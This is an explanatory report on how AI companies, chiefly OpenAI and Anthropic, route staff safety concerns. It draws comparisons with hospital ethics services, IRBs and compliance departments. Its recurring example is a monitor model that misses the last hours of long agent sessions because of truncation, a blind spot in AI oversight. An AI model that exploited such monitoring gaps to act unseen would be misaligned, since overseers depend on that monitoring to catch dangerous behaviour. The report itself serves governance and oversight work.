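# What makes internal escalation paths for AI risk work or fail

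## What is an internal escalation path?

An internal escalation path is the route a safety concern takes within an organization from the person who notices it to someone with the power to act. Parts of the route may be formal, such as a hotline or a review committee, but much of it is usually informal, such as a word with a manager or a comment on a shared document. At companies that build advanced AI models, the concern might be that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, that users can get around a safeguard, or that a team cut short a test before a launch. The term appears in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which tells staff how to bring up problems.

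Staff can also report concerns outside the company. OpenAI tells its employees that they may report to regulators, the police or Congress without warning the company first. But the people who can open the test records, repair a safeguard or postpone a launch mostly work inside the company, and they can often act the same week. An internal path is supposed to reach them in time. Here, "the reporter" means the person who raises the concern, and "the reviewers" means the person, team or committee that receives and assesses it.

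### One concern, five steps

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is helping to test a new model before its release. The model works as an agent, carrying out long programming tasks on its own, sometimes for hours. A second, smaller model monitors it by reading the record of each session and flagging anything dangerous for a person to check. Ten days before the release, the engineer finds that the monitor reads only the first part of the longest records because they exceed the amount of text it can take in. No person or model is checking the last hours of those sessions.

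For anything to come of this, the concern has to get through five steps: notice, raise, route, judge and act.

She has already noticed the problem, because she could open the raw records and knew how much of them the monitor should cover. A colleague who saw only the weekly count of flags would have found the low number reassuring.

Next she has to raise the matter with somebody as a concern. Mentioning it as a joke probably isn't enough. She may hesitate because she isn't sure the gap matters, the monitor belongs to another team, and people are unlikely to welcome the concern ten days before a release. If she keeps it to herself, the path has failed without the concern ever reaching a reviewer.

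Suppose she writes to her manager, who must then send the concern to reviewers who can understand it. The manager could reasonably choose the team that built the monitor, the company's safety staff or the compliance hotline. But the team that built the monitor may be inclined to defend it, and a compliance officer may not see what a truncated record implies.

To judge the concern, reviewers need facts that the engineer may not have, such as how many sessions ran past the cut-off, whether another safeguard covers the same gap, and what someone finds when they read the missing parts of fifty records. The reviewers may well conclude that the gap is harmless. The path has still worked if they looked properly and could have concluded otherwise.

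Finally, someone has to act on the concern by fixing the monitor, rerunning the tests, delaying the release, or accepting the risk and writing down why. Reviewers often lack the power to do any of this themselves, so the people who understand the concern have to take it to the people who control dates and budgets. Even a correct judgment may be of little use if it reaches them after the release.

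A concern must pass through every step in turn, so a strong step cannot make up for a weak one. If, for illustration, a sound concern had a four-in-five chance of getting through each step, independently of the others, its chance of getting through all five would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. An excellent review committee would improve the odds only at the fourth step.

### Broken rules, inadequate rules and disagreements

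What reviewers ought to do with the engineer's message depends on something she may not know, namely how the gap came about.

Many AI companies have a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules for managing severe risks from their most capable models. If this company's framework requires monitoring of every test session from start to finish, the engineer is reporting that someone broke a rule. The open questions are mostly factual, and an investigator can use documents and interviews to establish what the rule required, what the team did, and who knew. Since the investigation may find a named colleague at fault, that colleague needs a fair hearing, and the engineer's report needs to be handled discreetly.

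Suppose the framework instead requires only that each test have a monitor, and each test had one. The team then complied with the rule as written, and the engineer's message is a warning that the rules are inadequate. An investigator who looks for a violation will correctly find none and close the case, and the last hours of the long sessions will still go unread. The engineer's warning needs technical experts to assess it and someone with the authority to rewrite the rule.

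Or perhaps the head of testing already knew about the gap, asked for an estimate of the risk, and decided to go ahead. The engineer has read the reasoning and disagrees with the decision. Someone other than the person who made it should review her objection. That review also needs an end point, because a company that lets people reopen every lost argument indefinitely will soon stop listening to objections.

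Companies often run all of this through one channel. OpenAI distinguishes in writing between misconduct, which is mainly conduct that breaks the law or company policy, and AI safety concerns, which are good-faith worries that its technology could cause harm. Staff can escalate both kinds of report to the Compliance team or to an anonymous hotline that Compliance manages. This is not the same as the distinction between broken rules and inadequate rules. OpenAI's examples of a safety concern include weak monitoring, emerging risks from new capabilities, and noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework. But an intentional violation of its AI safety policies counts as misconduct. An engineer who found a breach of the framework might therefore have to know whether it was intentional before she could tell which category applied.

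OpenAI handles a concern according to its category. A credible allegation of misconduct leads to an investigation. A safety concern leads to a review by Compliance and subject experts, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The company asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If it did, the company says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is fair, but a well-debated decision can still be dangerous.

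Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has separate routes for different types of concern: an emergency system for incidents, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power, offers a better example of a procedure built around disagreement. Its *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2015) is for employees and contractors whose conscientious judgment differs from, for example, an established staff view or agency practice. The NRC expects informal discussion to settle most differences. When it doesn't, staff can turn to an open-door policy, use a "non-concurrence" process for documents still under review, or file a differing professional opinion. Allegations from outside the agency go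 through a separate program, though staff in one office manage both.

There is still a decent case for a single reporting channel. The engineer sees a truncated record, and perhaps only the head of testing knows whether anyone approved the truncation. If she must choose a category before she can report it, she has one more reason not to. A shared channel probably does little harm when the people who receive the reports sort them well. It does harm when they treat every report as the kind they know best, which for a compliance team is likely to be a broken rule.

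### Three older arrangements

Hospitals, research institutions and large companies have been receiving concerns and reviewing risky proposals for decades, and each has an arrangement relevant to AI.

Clinical ethics consultation is a hospital service that advises staff, patients and families on ethical questions, such as whether to continue a treatment that may have become futile. It began in the 1970s and became an established practice in the late 1980s, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021). A committee or a single consultant may do the work. Anyone involved in a case can ask for a consultation, and the consultants generally wait until somebody does. Under the American Medical Association's *10.7.1 Ethics Consultations* (2022), consultants are advisors and educators whose recommendations nobody has to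 accept, though a physician who declines one should explain why. Loma Linda University Medical Center's policy, *Clinical Ethics Consultations*, also leaves clinicians free to implement the suggestions or not. Many ethics committees also teach and help write hospital policy. Under the American Medical Association's *10.7 Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions* (2022), they should include at least one representative of the community.

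An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on human subjects to protect their rights and welfare. The main American rules are in the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a version of the federal "Common Rule" from the Department of Health and Human Services. Researchers have to bring their proposals to the board because federally supported studies, apart from some exempt categories, may not begin without its approval. A board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are nonscientific and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse, and it can later suspend a study if researchers depart from its requirements or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. Officials of the institution may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. The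 eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution* places the same limit on officials for research under the Food and Drug Administration's regulations. The chair or one experienced member can approve certain low-risk studies and minor changes alone, but refusal requires the full procedure.

A compliance function is the department that checks whether a company obeys the law and its own rules, and it usually runs the hotline. Its staff receive complaints from employees and also look for problems themselves through audits and monitoring. American companies have had a financial reason to build such departments since 1991, when federal guidelines took effect under which a convicted company can receive a lower fine if it already had an effective program for preventing and detecting crime. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) traces this provision to an attempt by the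 US Sentencing Commission to make companies police themselves. In 2004 the Commission strengthened the criteria for an effective program, for example by requiring training that reaches the upper levels of a company.

Companies differ in whether the compliance department's decisions are binding. Often its staff investigate and managers decide what to do about the findings. At OpenAI, the investigator takes the findings to the appropriate manager to determine the outcome. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), a guide for prosecutors, includes a question about whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal. It also uses the term "paper program" for a program that exists mostly in documents.

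| | Created to | Who brings matters | When it acts | Does its word bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical ethics consultation | Help people decide hard cases in patient care | Anyone involved in the case | When someone asks | No |
| Institutional review board | Protect human research subjects | Researchers, who must | Before the study starts, and sometimes during it | Yes, a refusal stands |
| Compliance function | Keep the company within the law and its own rules | Employees, plus its own audits | After a report or a warning sign, and through routine checks | Varies; managers often decide |

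### What they have in common with an AI company

Nobody designed these arrangements for AI, and each resembles only a part of the problem.

The hospital service gives advice on request. A nurse who thinks a patient's care has gone wrong may have an expert adviser in the same building, but the adviser learns of the case only if someone calls. An AI company's safety team is in the same position if project leaders consult it only when they feel the need, because a leader who sees no problem with the monitor won't ask about it.

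A safety review that every model must pass before release is closer to an IRB. This gate operates whether or not anybody is worried, so less depends on the engineer raising a concern. Its reviewers still depend heavily on what applicants submit. If the testing team's file describes the sessions as monitored, the unread hours may never come up. A gate can also decay into rubber-stamping, which means approving proposals without a review that could have changed the outcome. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether this has happened, because a committee that approves every proposal may have sent half of them back for repairs first, while one that refuses a few may have barely read the rest.

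Compliance staff investigate the company that pays them, sets their budget and decides whether to promote them. They are prone to role conflict, which means having two duties that can require opposite actions. If the officer who receives the engineer's report had spent the spring advising the testing team on how to satisfy the framework, she would have to investigate her own advice in order to investigate the team. Even if she were honest, she might believe the team's explanation too easily. Hospital ethics consultants and AI safety reviewers can face the same conflict when they help shape a plan and then have to assess it.

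The usual remedy is to insulate reviewers and reporters so that their employer can't punish or reward them for their conclusions. Some safeguards concern the reviewers' place in the organization. Prosecutors at the U.S. Department of Justice ask whether compliance staff have direct access to the board of directors, and whether senior managers attend their meetings with the board. Other safeguards limit the role of reviewers who have a personal stake in the outcome. Under the HHS text, an IRB member with a conflicting interest in a project may provide information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

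Reporters mainly need protection from retaliation, which is harm done to someone at work because they raised a concern. OpenAI counts demotion, attempted dismissal and deliberate isolation as retaliation. An anonymous hotline also offers some protection, but not much in a case like the engineer's. If only four people ever open the raw records, a report about what is in them must have come from one of those four.

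## What paths do frontier AI companies have?

By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading AI companies that had published a policy on how staff can report a safety concern and who will deal with it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns. The two policies are detailed enough to trace a concern through each company's process, though they show only what the company intends to do.

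### OpenAI's route

Suppose the engineer who found the gap in the monitoring works at OpenAI. OpenAI would want her to raise it in an ordinary conversation first, because resolving a safety concern tends to require a lot of context. This makes sense here, since the team that built the monitor could confirm the cut-off in an afternoon, while a hotline officer would first have to learn what the monitor does. OpenAI also expects managers to take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly.

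If the conversation doesn't help, or she would rather not have it, she can go to the Compliance team at any time. She can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 and runs around the clock (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance can ask her questions through the hotline without learning who she is, and would probably need to ask which records she opened.

Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts, though AIWI couldn't tell from the policy whether these experts are internal or external. The reviewers may end the review if they conclude that the right people have made the decision or are making it. Otherwise they can pass the concern to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a staff body that reviews severe risks and advises the leadership; to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that oversees safety decisions; or to the company's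 senior leaders themselves. OpenAI sets no criteria for choosing among the three, so whether the engineer's concern reaches the board depends largely on Compliance.

Because OpenAI doesn't regard this review as a formal investigation, the engineer also lacks several assurances that the company gives people who report misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case, sends an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances, and may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. Someone who reports a safety concern can expect to hear when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline for this. With the release ten days away, the engineer might not get her answer until the model is out.

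AIWI had evaluated the previous version of the policy, a three-page document from 2024, and made 13 recommendations. It found that the 13-page revision met eight of them at least partly, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the recommendations arrived. In the revision, OpenAI gave Compliance a central role in place of the Legal team, made AI safety concerns a separate category, and introduced deadlines. AIWI seems generous in crediting the deadlines, since OpenAI applies them only to misconduct reports.

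Most of the remaining gaps concern what happens after a report. OpenAI doesn't describe any way for a reporter to appeal an outcome she disagrees with, or to take the matter directly to the SSC. It doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of the Legal team, HR and the executives. It doesn't commit to measuring how well the system works, or to telling the board and staff how often people use it. AIWI also listed duties under California's frontier AI law that OpenAI had not written into the policy, including a separate route for reports about senior leaders. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and said OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down.

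### Anthropic's route

Anthropic's published policy, from December 2025, covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic had not published its policies on other kinds of misconduct, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

An employee can report a breach anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline platform. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP, who at that time was Jared Kaplan. A report about the RSO goes to Anthropic's President instead. Anthropic also promised to check compliance with the policy through continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI knew of no other frontier AI company that had publicly committed to monitoring its own reporting system.

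Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, also sets rules for handling reports. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. Anthropic commits to investigating each report promptly, correcting any problems it substantiates, and documenting the report and its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. OpenAI makes no comparable promise in its policy.

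The weak point in Anthropic's process is that the duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can conflict. The RSO approves decisions to develop and deploy models, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), proposes changes to it, and receives reports of violations. If an engineer reported that Anthropic was about to release a model without monitoring that the RSP required, she could be asking the RSO to investigate a release that the RSO had approved.

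Anthropic requires at least one recipient of any report about the RSO's own conduct to be a board member. But someone has to decide which reports count, and a complaint about almost any release touches on the RSO's approval of it. The two documents also name different recipients, since the December policy sends reports about the RSO to the President. Anthropic can satisfy both rules if its President is a director, but then the only board member to receive the report might be another executive. For most reporters, being able to choose a recipient outside the RSO's chain of command is probably the more useful safeguard, as long as they know they have that option.

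### What happens to each kind of concern

The two companies treat broken rules, inadequate rules and disagreements quite differently.

At OpenAI, which of the two procedures a report of a broken rule gets depends on whether the violation was intentional. The engineer's report gets fact-finding, interviews and the 30-day update if the violation was intentional, but only the review without deadlines if a colleague misread the Preparedness Framework. Compliance could avoid guessing about intent by starting a formal investigation whenever the facts are unclear, and it may already do so.

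OpenAI's route works fairly well when a rule is inadequate. If nobody knew that the monitor stopped early, the decision-makers lacked sufficient information, so the reviewers have a reason to escalate even though nobody did anything wrong.

The engineer is least likely to succeed if the head of testing knew about the gap, looked at an estimate of the risk and consulted the relevant colleagues. Compliance could then close the matter without judging whether the estimate was sound. A subject expert who thought the estimate was badly wrong might still push for escalation, but OpenAI doesn't require the reviewers to reconsider the decision on its merits.

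Anthropic's anonymous channel is designed for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That limit has mattered more since February 2026, because Anthropic now separates its commitments from its ambitions. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it calls "not hard commitments." It also recommends safety measures for the whole industry that it says it can't commit to following unilaterally. An employee who sees the company miss one of these goals has a serious concern but may have no violation to report.

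The engineer might still have a case. Anthropic periodically publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and describe the safeguards in place. It commits to either following those descriptions in practice or tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations. If a Risk Report described the monitor as covering whole sessions, she could point to an unreported deviation. If it described the sessions only as "monitored," her case would be much weaker.

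Anthropic's RSP channel may also not cover some safeguard failures. The RSP's current thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation in a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements. Someone who found a broken cybersecurity safeguard might therefore have to use one of the unpublished policies, depending on how Anthropic interprets the scope of its RSP channel.

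Anthropic staff who think a rule is inadequate can use the company's general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so a good suggestion could lead to a revision. But in its public summary of the forum, Anthropic does not name anyone who must respond to suggestions or set a deadline for responses.

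On paper, Anthropic gives internal disagreement a better hearing than OpenAI does. Before Anthropic approves a Risk Report, it asks for internal feedback on weaknesses in the method and gaps in the analysis. That feedback goes to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer along with the report, and later to the board. An engineer who thinks the company has underestimated the danger of unread sessions can get her objection to the board without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. But Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model, so if she objects to a release ten days away, there may be no report for her to comment on.

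### Who decides on a release

Even when reviewers accept a concern, whoever controls the release still has to be persuaded. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, under the current rules, whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models. The company doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally learn of the decision afterwards. The LTBT is a body of trustees who elect members of Anthropic's board and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic presents it as protection against short-term commercial and shareholder pressure. A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the LTBT only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already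 create. Requiring extra approval here is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive.

In April 2026, the trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But trustees who considered an ordinary release unsafe still could not veto it directly, and would probably have to work through the directors they elect.

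OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership makes the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes a provision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets leaders decide without the SAG's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's freedom to override its advisers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and a panel of seven outside experts assigns the index's grades.

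Each company thus has something the other lacks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave OpenAI 90% and Anthropic 10% for having an advisory committee for risk. They gave OpenAI 0% and Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer, but couldn't tell whether the job of Anthropic's RSO was to make decisions or to challenge them. The list of duties in version 3.4 suggests it is both.

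At Anthropic, the engineer has to convince one of the two people who decide, and that person is also responsible for the safety policy. At OpenAI, she may convince the whole SAG and still be overruled, though the board then has an express power to step in. Neither arrangement helps much if her concern reaches the decision-makers late or only as a summary.

The decision-makers' existing commitments also matter. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whether or not its competitors did the same, so a reporter could argue that this commitment required a delay. Anthropic has since made its firmest commitments to delay conditional on what competitors are doing, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. A reporter today would therefore more often have to argue that a delay is wise, which is harder than showing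 that the company would otherwise break a commitment.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, offers a fair defense of the change, which is that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also considers the new Risk Reports and Roadmaps valuable, but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. Employees who can compare a Risk Report with what they see at work are therefore a particularly useful check. In version 3.4, Anthropic narrowed the group that can do this fully. It previously shared the unredacted reports with all staff holding regular clearance. Those staff now receive a minimally redacted version, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted one.

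### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders can find out much less about the other three companies. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them, and scored the company's risk governance at 12%, against 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still couldn't establish which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google DeepMind employees may well know whom to approach, but outsiders can't check whether that person has the power to act.

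Meta's framework was clearer about decisions. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for its protocol on whether to proceed with a model, the same score as Anthropic and OpenAI, and noted that it mentions a specific leadership team. The weakness seems to be at an earlier step, when employees raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticize the company. Employees who hear of such a case may reasonably doubt the policy's value.

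At xAI, the difficulty is instead in acting on reports. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its commitment to protect staff who report noncompliance with its framework, but only 10% for its protocol on whether to proceed with a model. As of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no procedure connecting a breach of the company's risk thresholds to its deployment decisions. Apparently, an xAI engineer could correctly report that a model had crossed a threshold, and no one would be obliged to hold the release.

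### What the companies told a survey

For the 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies detailed questions about their internal reporting systems. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies in the index returned the survey and that Meta did not. One of the five, the Chinese company Z.ai, declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing. The answers below are self-reported by the other four companies and predate the current OpenAI and Anthropic policies.

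| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No | Yes, citing its code of conduct | No |
| Does it cover breaches of the safety framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it cover safety concerns that may break no rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but with no technical measures specified |
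| Are there deadlines? | No | No answer | Yes, with an outcome within 90 days | No |
| Could contracts deter staff from speaking publicly about safety? | Yes | No | Yes | No answer |

All four companies also said in the survey that the people who handle reports can open investigations on their own initiative, even into senior management, and can bring in outside experts without anyone's approval. If that is accurate, they have about as much freedom to investigate as a compliance officer could ask for. But AIWI found no explanation in OpenAI's 2026 policy of how the company secures this independence, and the survey provides no way to test the companies' claim.

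Some of the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute are hard to reconcile with other evidence. OpenAI said that reporters could go to a board member or a board committee, but its 2026 policy lists neither as a recipient. xAI said that its internal policy covered only violations of law, but its public framework includes protection for people who report noncompliance with the framework. Google DeepMind said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, but when the institute scored the companies' policies, it gave Google zero out of ten on that item. Perhaps the deadline is in an internal document that the scorers didn't see.

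Those item scores, which also predate the current OpenAI and Anthropic policies, show that the companies had written much more about how to report a concern than about how they would judge it. For reporting channels and coverage, OpenAI scored 8 out of 10, while Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 7 each. For investigating reports, the same four companies scored between 1 and 3. None of the eight companies scored above zero for an appeal process or for tracking how well its system worked.

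A company's rating also depends heavily on which document an assessor reads. Stelling and colleagues read the safety frameworks and gave xAI 75% for its provisions on speaking up. OpenAI got 25% because its framework contained no commitment against retaliation. The Future of Life Institute scored the whistleblowing policies and gave OpenAI an average of 4.8 out of 10 and xAI 1.0. Both results can be right, but an employee deciding whether to speak up needs to know which document the company would follow in her case.

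By the 2026 edition, Meta had started answering the survey and xAI had stopped. The reviewers now had access to the newer OpenAI and Anthropic policies. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F for governance and accountability, a category that combines a company's structure with its whistleblowing policy and record. These grades are expert judgments of mostly public material, and three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing.

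Figures on actual use would be more informative than any of these ratings. Anthropic informally shared some figures on its own system during a review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. But as of December 2025, AIWI knew of no AI company that published how many reports its staff made and what resulted from them.

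## Why do people who see a problem stay silent?

The best long-run figures on how often people use an internal channel come from hospitals. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) repeated a national survey from 1999–2000. The new survey went to the person most involved in ethics work at each of 600 randomly selected general hospitals, and 77.1% responded. An estimated 86.3% of American general hospitals had an ethics consultation service, but the median hospital handled only three case consultations a year, the same number as in 2000.

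Hospitals vary widely around that median. Fox and colleagues put the national total at 68,000 case consultations a year, up 94% since 2000, or roughly 17 for each hospital with a service. Much of the growth came from large hospitals, and the median more than doubled in those with 400 or more beds. But half of American general hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a service there may go months without a call.

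A small hospital has fewer hard cases, but it probably still sees more than three difficult decisions a year about when to stop treatment or who may speak for a patient. The people who run ethics programs in the smallest hospitals seem to agree. They were more likely than others to name underuse as their greatest challenge, according to *Data on ethics programs fill knowledge gap*, a trade article on the same survey. The reasons they gave included staff not knowing about the service, not understanding its role or not seeing a need for it.

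### Perhaps people settle problems informally

A more cheerful explanation for the low number of ethics consultations is that colleagues may already be discussing the issues with each other. Carter, Brockman and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are There So Few Ethics Consults in Children's Hospitals?*, counted nine regular venues for discussing ethical issues at one children's hospital, including ward rounds, a nursing forum and case conferences. Formal consultations made up a tiny percentage of those discussions.

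Ethisphere, a firm that works with corporate compliance departments, reports that 64% of employees took concerns about misconduct to a manager and 23% used a hotline. The Ethics Resource Center (2010) found that the hotline is one of the last places employees go. Engineers at an AI company could therefore be raising problems every day even if its hotline rarely rings. OpenAI, for example, asks staff to start with a conversation.

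Informal talk probably doesn't explain all of the silence, though. If people had already settled their problems that way, promoting a formal service should make little difference, but requests for ethics consultations at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio rose after it did so. In 2014 the hospital enlarged its ethics committee and began to expand ethics teaching for staff. *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making* (Bosompim, Aultman and Pope, 2024) reviewed all 74 consultations there between January 2001 and July 2019. Requests averaged about three a year up to 2015, with none in 2005 or 2008, and eight a year from 2016 on.

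These are small numbers from one hospital, and cases were also becoming more complex. But Bosompim and colleagues suspect that many staff and parents didn't know about the service or how to use it. They found that physicians made 78% of the requests and nurses 4%. Nurses spend more time at the bedside than anyone, so they probably had more problems that conversation couldn't solve than they brought to the service.

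Surveys of employees offer a more direct test, because they ask people who knew of wrongdoing whether they reported it. In a 2007 American survey described by Compliance Week, 42% of employees did not report misconduct at all, even to a supervisor, which was the most common way of reporting it. In a Gallup study, 24% of respondents knew of unethical behavior at work in the past year, and 47% of those reported it. A later Gallup analysis, Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, found that 40% reported it, although nine in ten employees in a 2020 survey had said they would if they saw it.

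An empty reporting inbox doesn't prove that people are silent, but much of the silence is real, and informal discussion can hide it. Suppose an engineer notices that the monitor doesn't read the last hours of long sessions. She mentions it to the colleague who built the monitor, gets a shrug and drops the subject. She has discussed the problem informally, but those hours still go unread.

### The reasons hospital staff give

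*Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* (Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked staff at the University of California San Diego's hospitals why they didn't call the ethics service. The service is busy by national standards, handling about 115 consultations a year, and its five consultants take turns on call, day and night. In 2019 the ethics committee sent the anonymous online survey to about 3,800 physicians, nurses and advance practice providers (a group that includes physician assistants) and received 295 responses.

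Among the respondents, 92% of the physicians and 85% of the nurses had faced an ethical dilemma while caring for a patient, but only 51% of the physicians and 35% of the nurses had ever requested a consultation. Those who had never requested one could choose several reasons from a list. The "attending physician" in the table is the senior doctor responsible for the patient.

| Reason for never requesting a consultation | Physicians (73) | Nurses (65) |
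|---|---|---|
| Did not know the service existed | 33% | 25% |
| Did not know how to contact it | 16% | 31% |
| Never felt the need for its help | 41% | 26% |
| Did not believe consultations help | 0% | 6% |
| Thought it would delay or complicate decisions | 10% | 8% |
| Thought the attending physician would not agree | 3% | 17% |
| Other | 66% | 52% |

The survey drew responses from 10% of physicians and 5.5% of nurses, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for the whole staff. The bias could run in either direction. The survey may understate ignorance of the ethics service, because people who had never heard of it may have ignored an email about it. But people with a grievance against the service may have been especially keen to reply.

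The contrast over the attending physician is striking, but it rests on 11 nurses and two physicians. It is also partly to be expected, because many physicians are themselves the attending physician and have nobody above them who could disagree. "Other" was the most common answer in both groups. The survey is much better evidence that these reasons exist than of how common each is.

People stay silent for four kinds of reasons: they don't know about the escalation channel, think using it is pointless, defer to rank, or are afraid. Each needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

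### Not knowing the channel

About a quarter of the nurses who had never asked the San Diego ethics committee for help didn't know its service existed, even though a consultant was always on call and four-fifths of the respondents had worked there for more than five years. The committee had thought the service was well known, but one nurse wrote that they "did not know nursing could call Ethics."

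Employees elsewhere are also often unaware of the reporting channels they have. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Institute of Business Ethics, only 61% of employees were aware of a confidential way to speak up at their workplace. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, a research review, describes some employees who made the opposite mistake and assumed that their organization had a formal reporting system when it had none.

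This is the easiest cause to fix. The San Diego committee posted a page on the hospital intranet saying that anyone may request a consultation, and began weekly ethics rounds in three critical care units. At another hospital, requests from nurses rose after staff made an effort to reach them, according to *Many nurses hesitate to ask for ethics consult*.

An AI company should tell staff how to report concerns without waiting for them to ask. One insider said of their company's whistleblowing procedures, in comments to AIWI, that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly." In a small team, asking how to report a concern may reveal that someone has one. The company should also explain which concerns its hotline covers. An engineer may know the hotline exists but assume it is for fraud and harassment, not for a monitor that complies with every rule but misses half of what it should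 read.

### Expecting nothing to change

In the company surveys, people who stayed silent often doubted that a report would do any good. Silent respondents in Gallup's study gave this reason most often, ahead of fear of retaliation. In the 2007 survey, 54% feared that a report would make no difference. Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct*, a law firm's summary of another survey, also gives the belief that nothing would change as the main reason for silence.

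The same summary helps explain why so few people choose hotlines. Although 63% of those surveyed saw the option of anonymity as a positive, most people who reported something gave it up and went to a supervisor first. They wanted the problem fixed, and a supervisor may seem more likely to fix it than a stranger on the phone.

In some surveys, other reasons for silence are about as common as futility. Fear of jeopardizing one's job and doubt that the organization would act tied at 34% in the Institute of Business Ethics' 2024 survey, according to Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace*. In *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers*, a survey of 385 British radiographers about bullying, 27.8% cited distrust of the reporting system, 26.0% the belief that nothing would change and 23.4% fear of retaliation.

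*Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviews 110 articles on why health workers don't report incidents. Fear of adverse consequences was the barrier mentioned most often, with 161 of 748 mentions, compared with 110 for problems with the reporting process. These counts show how often researchers wrote about each barrier, which isn't the same as how often it stopped someone from reporting.

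People who stay silent because they expect nothing to happen are sometimes right. In San Diego, 93% of the physicians who answered the question believed that the medical team had acted on the ethics consultants' recommendations, compared with 73% of the nurses. Because the recommendations are only advisory, a nurse who calls the consultants against the attending physician's wishes may well see nothing happen. One nurse described the service as "powerless in the face of powerful surgeons," and another complained that it rubberstamps doctors' decisions. A corporate hotline may not even work. Soltes, in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, sent test inquiries to companies and found at least one obstacle on the phone, web or email channel at 20% of them.

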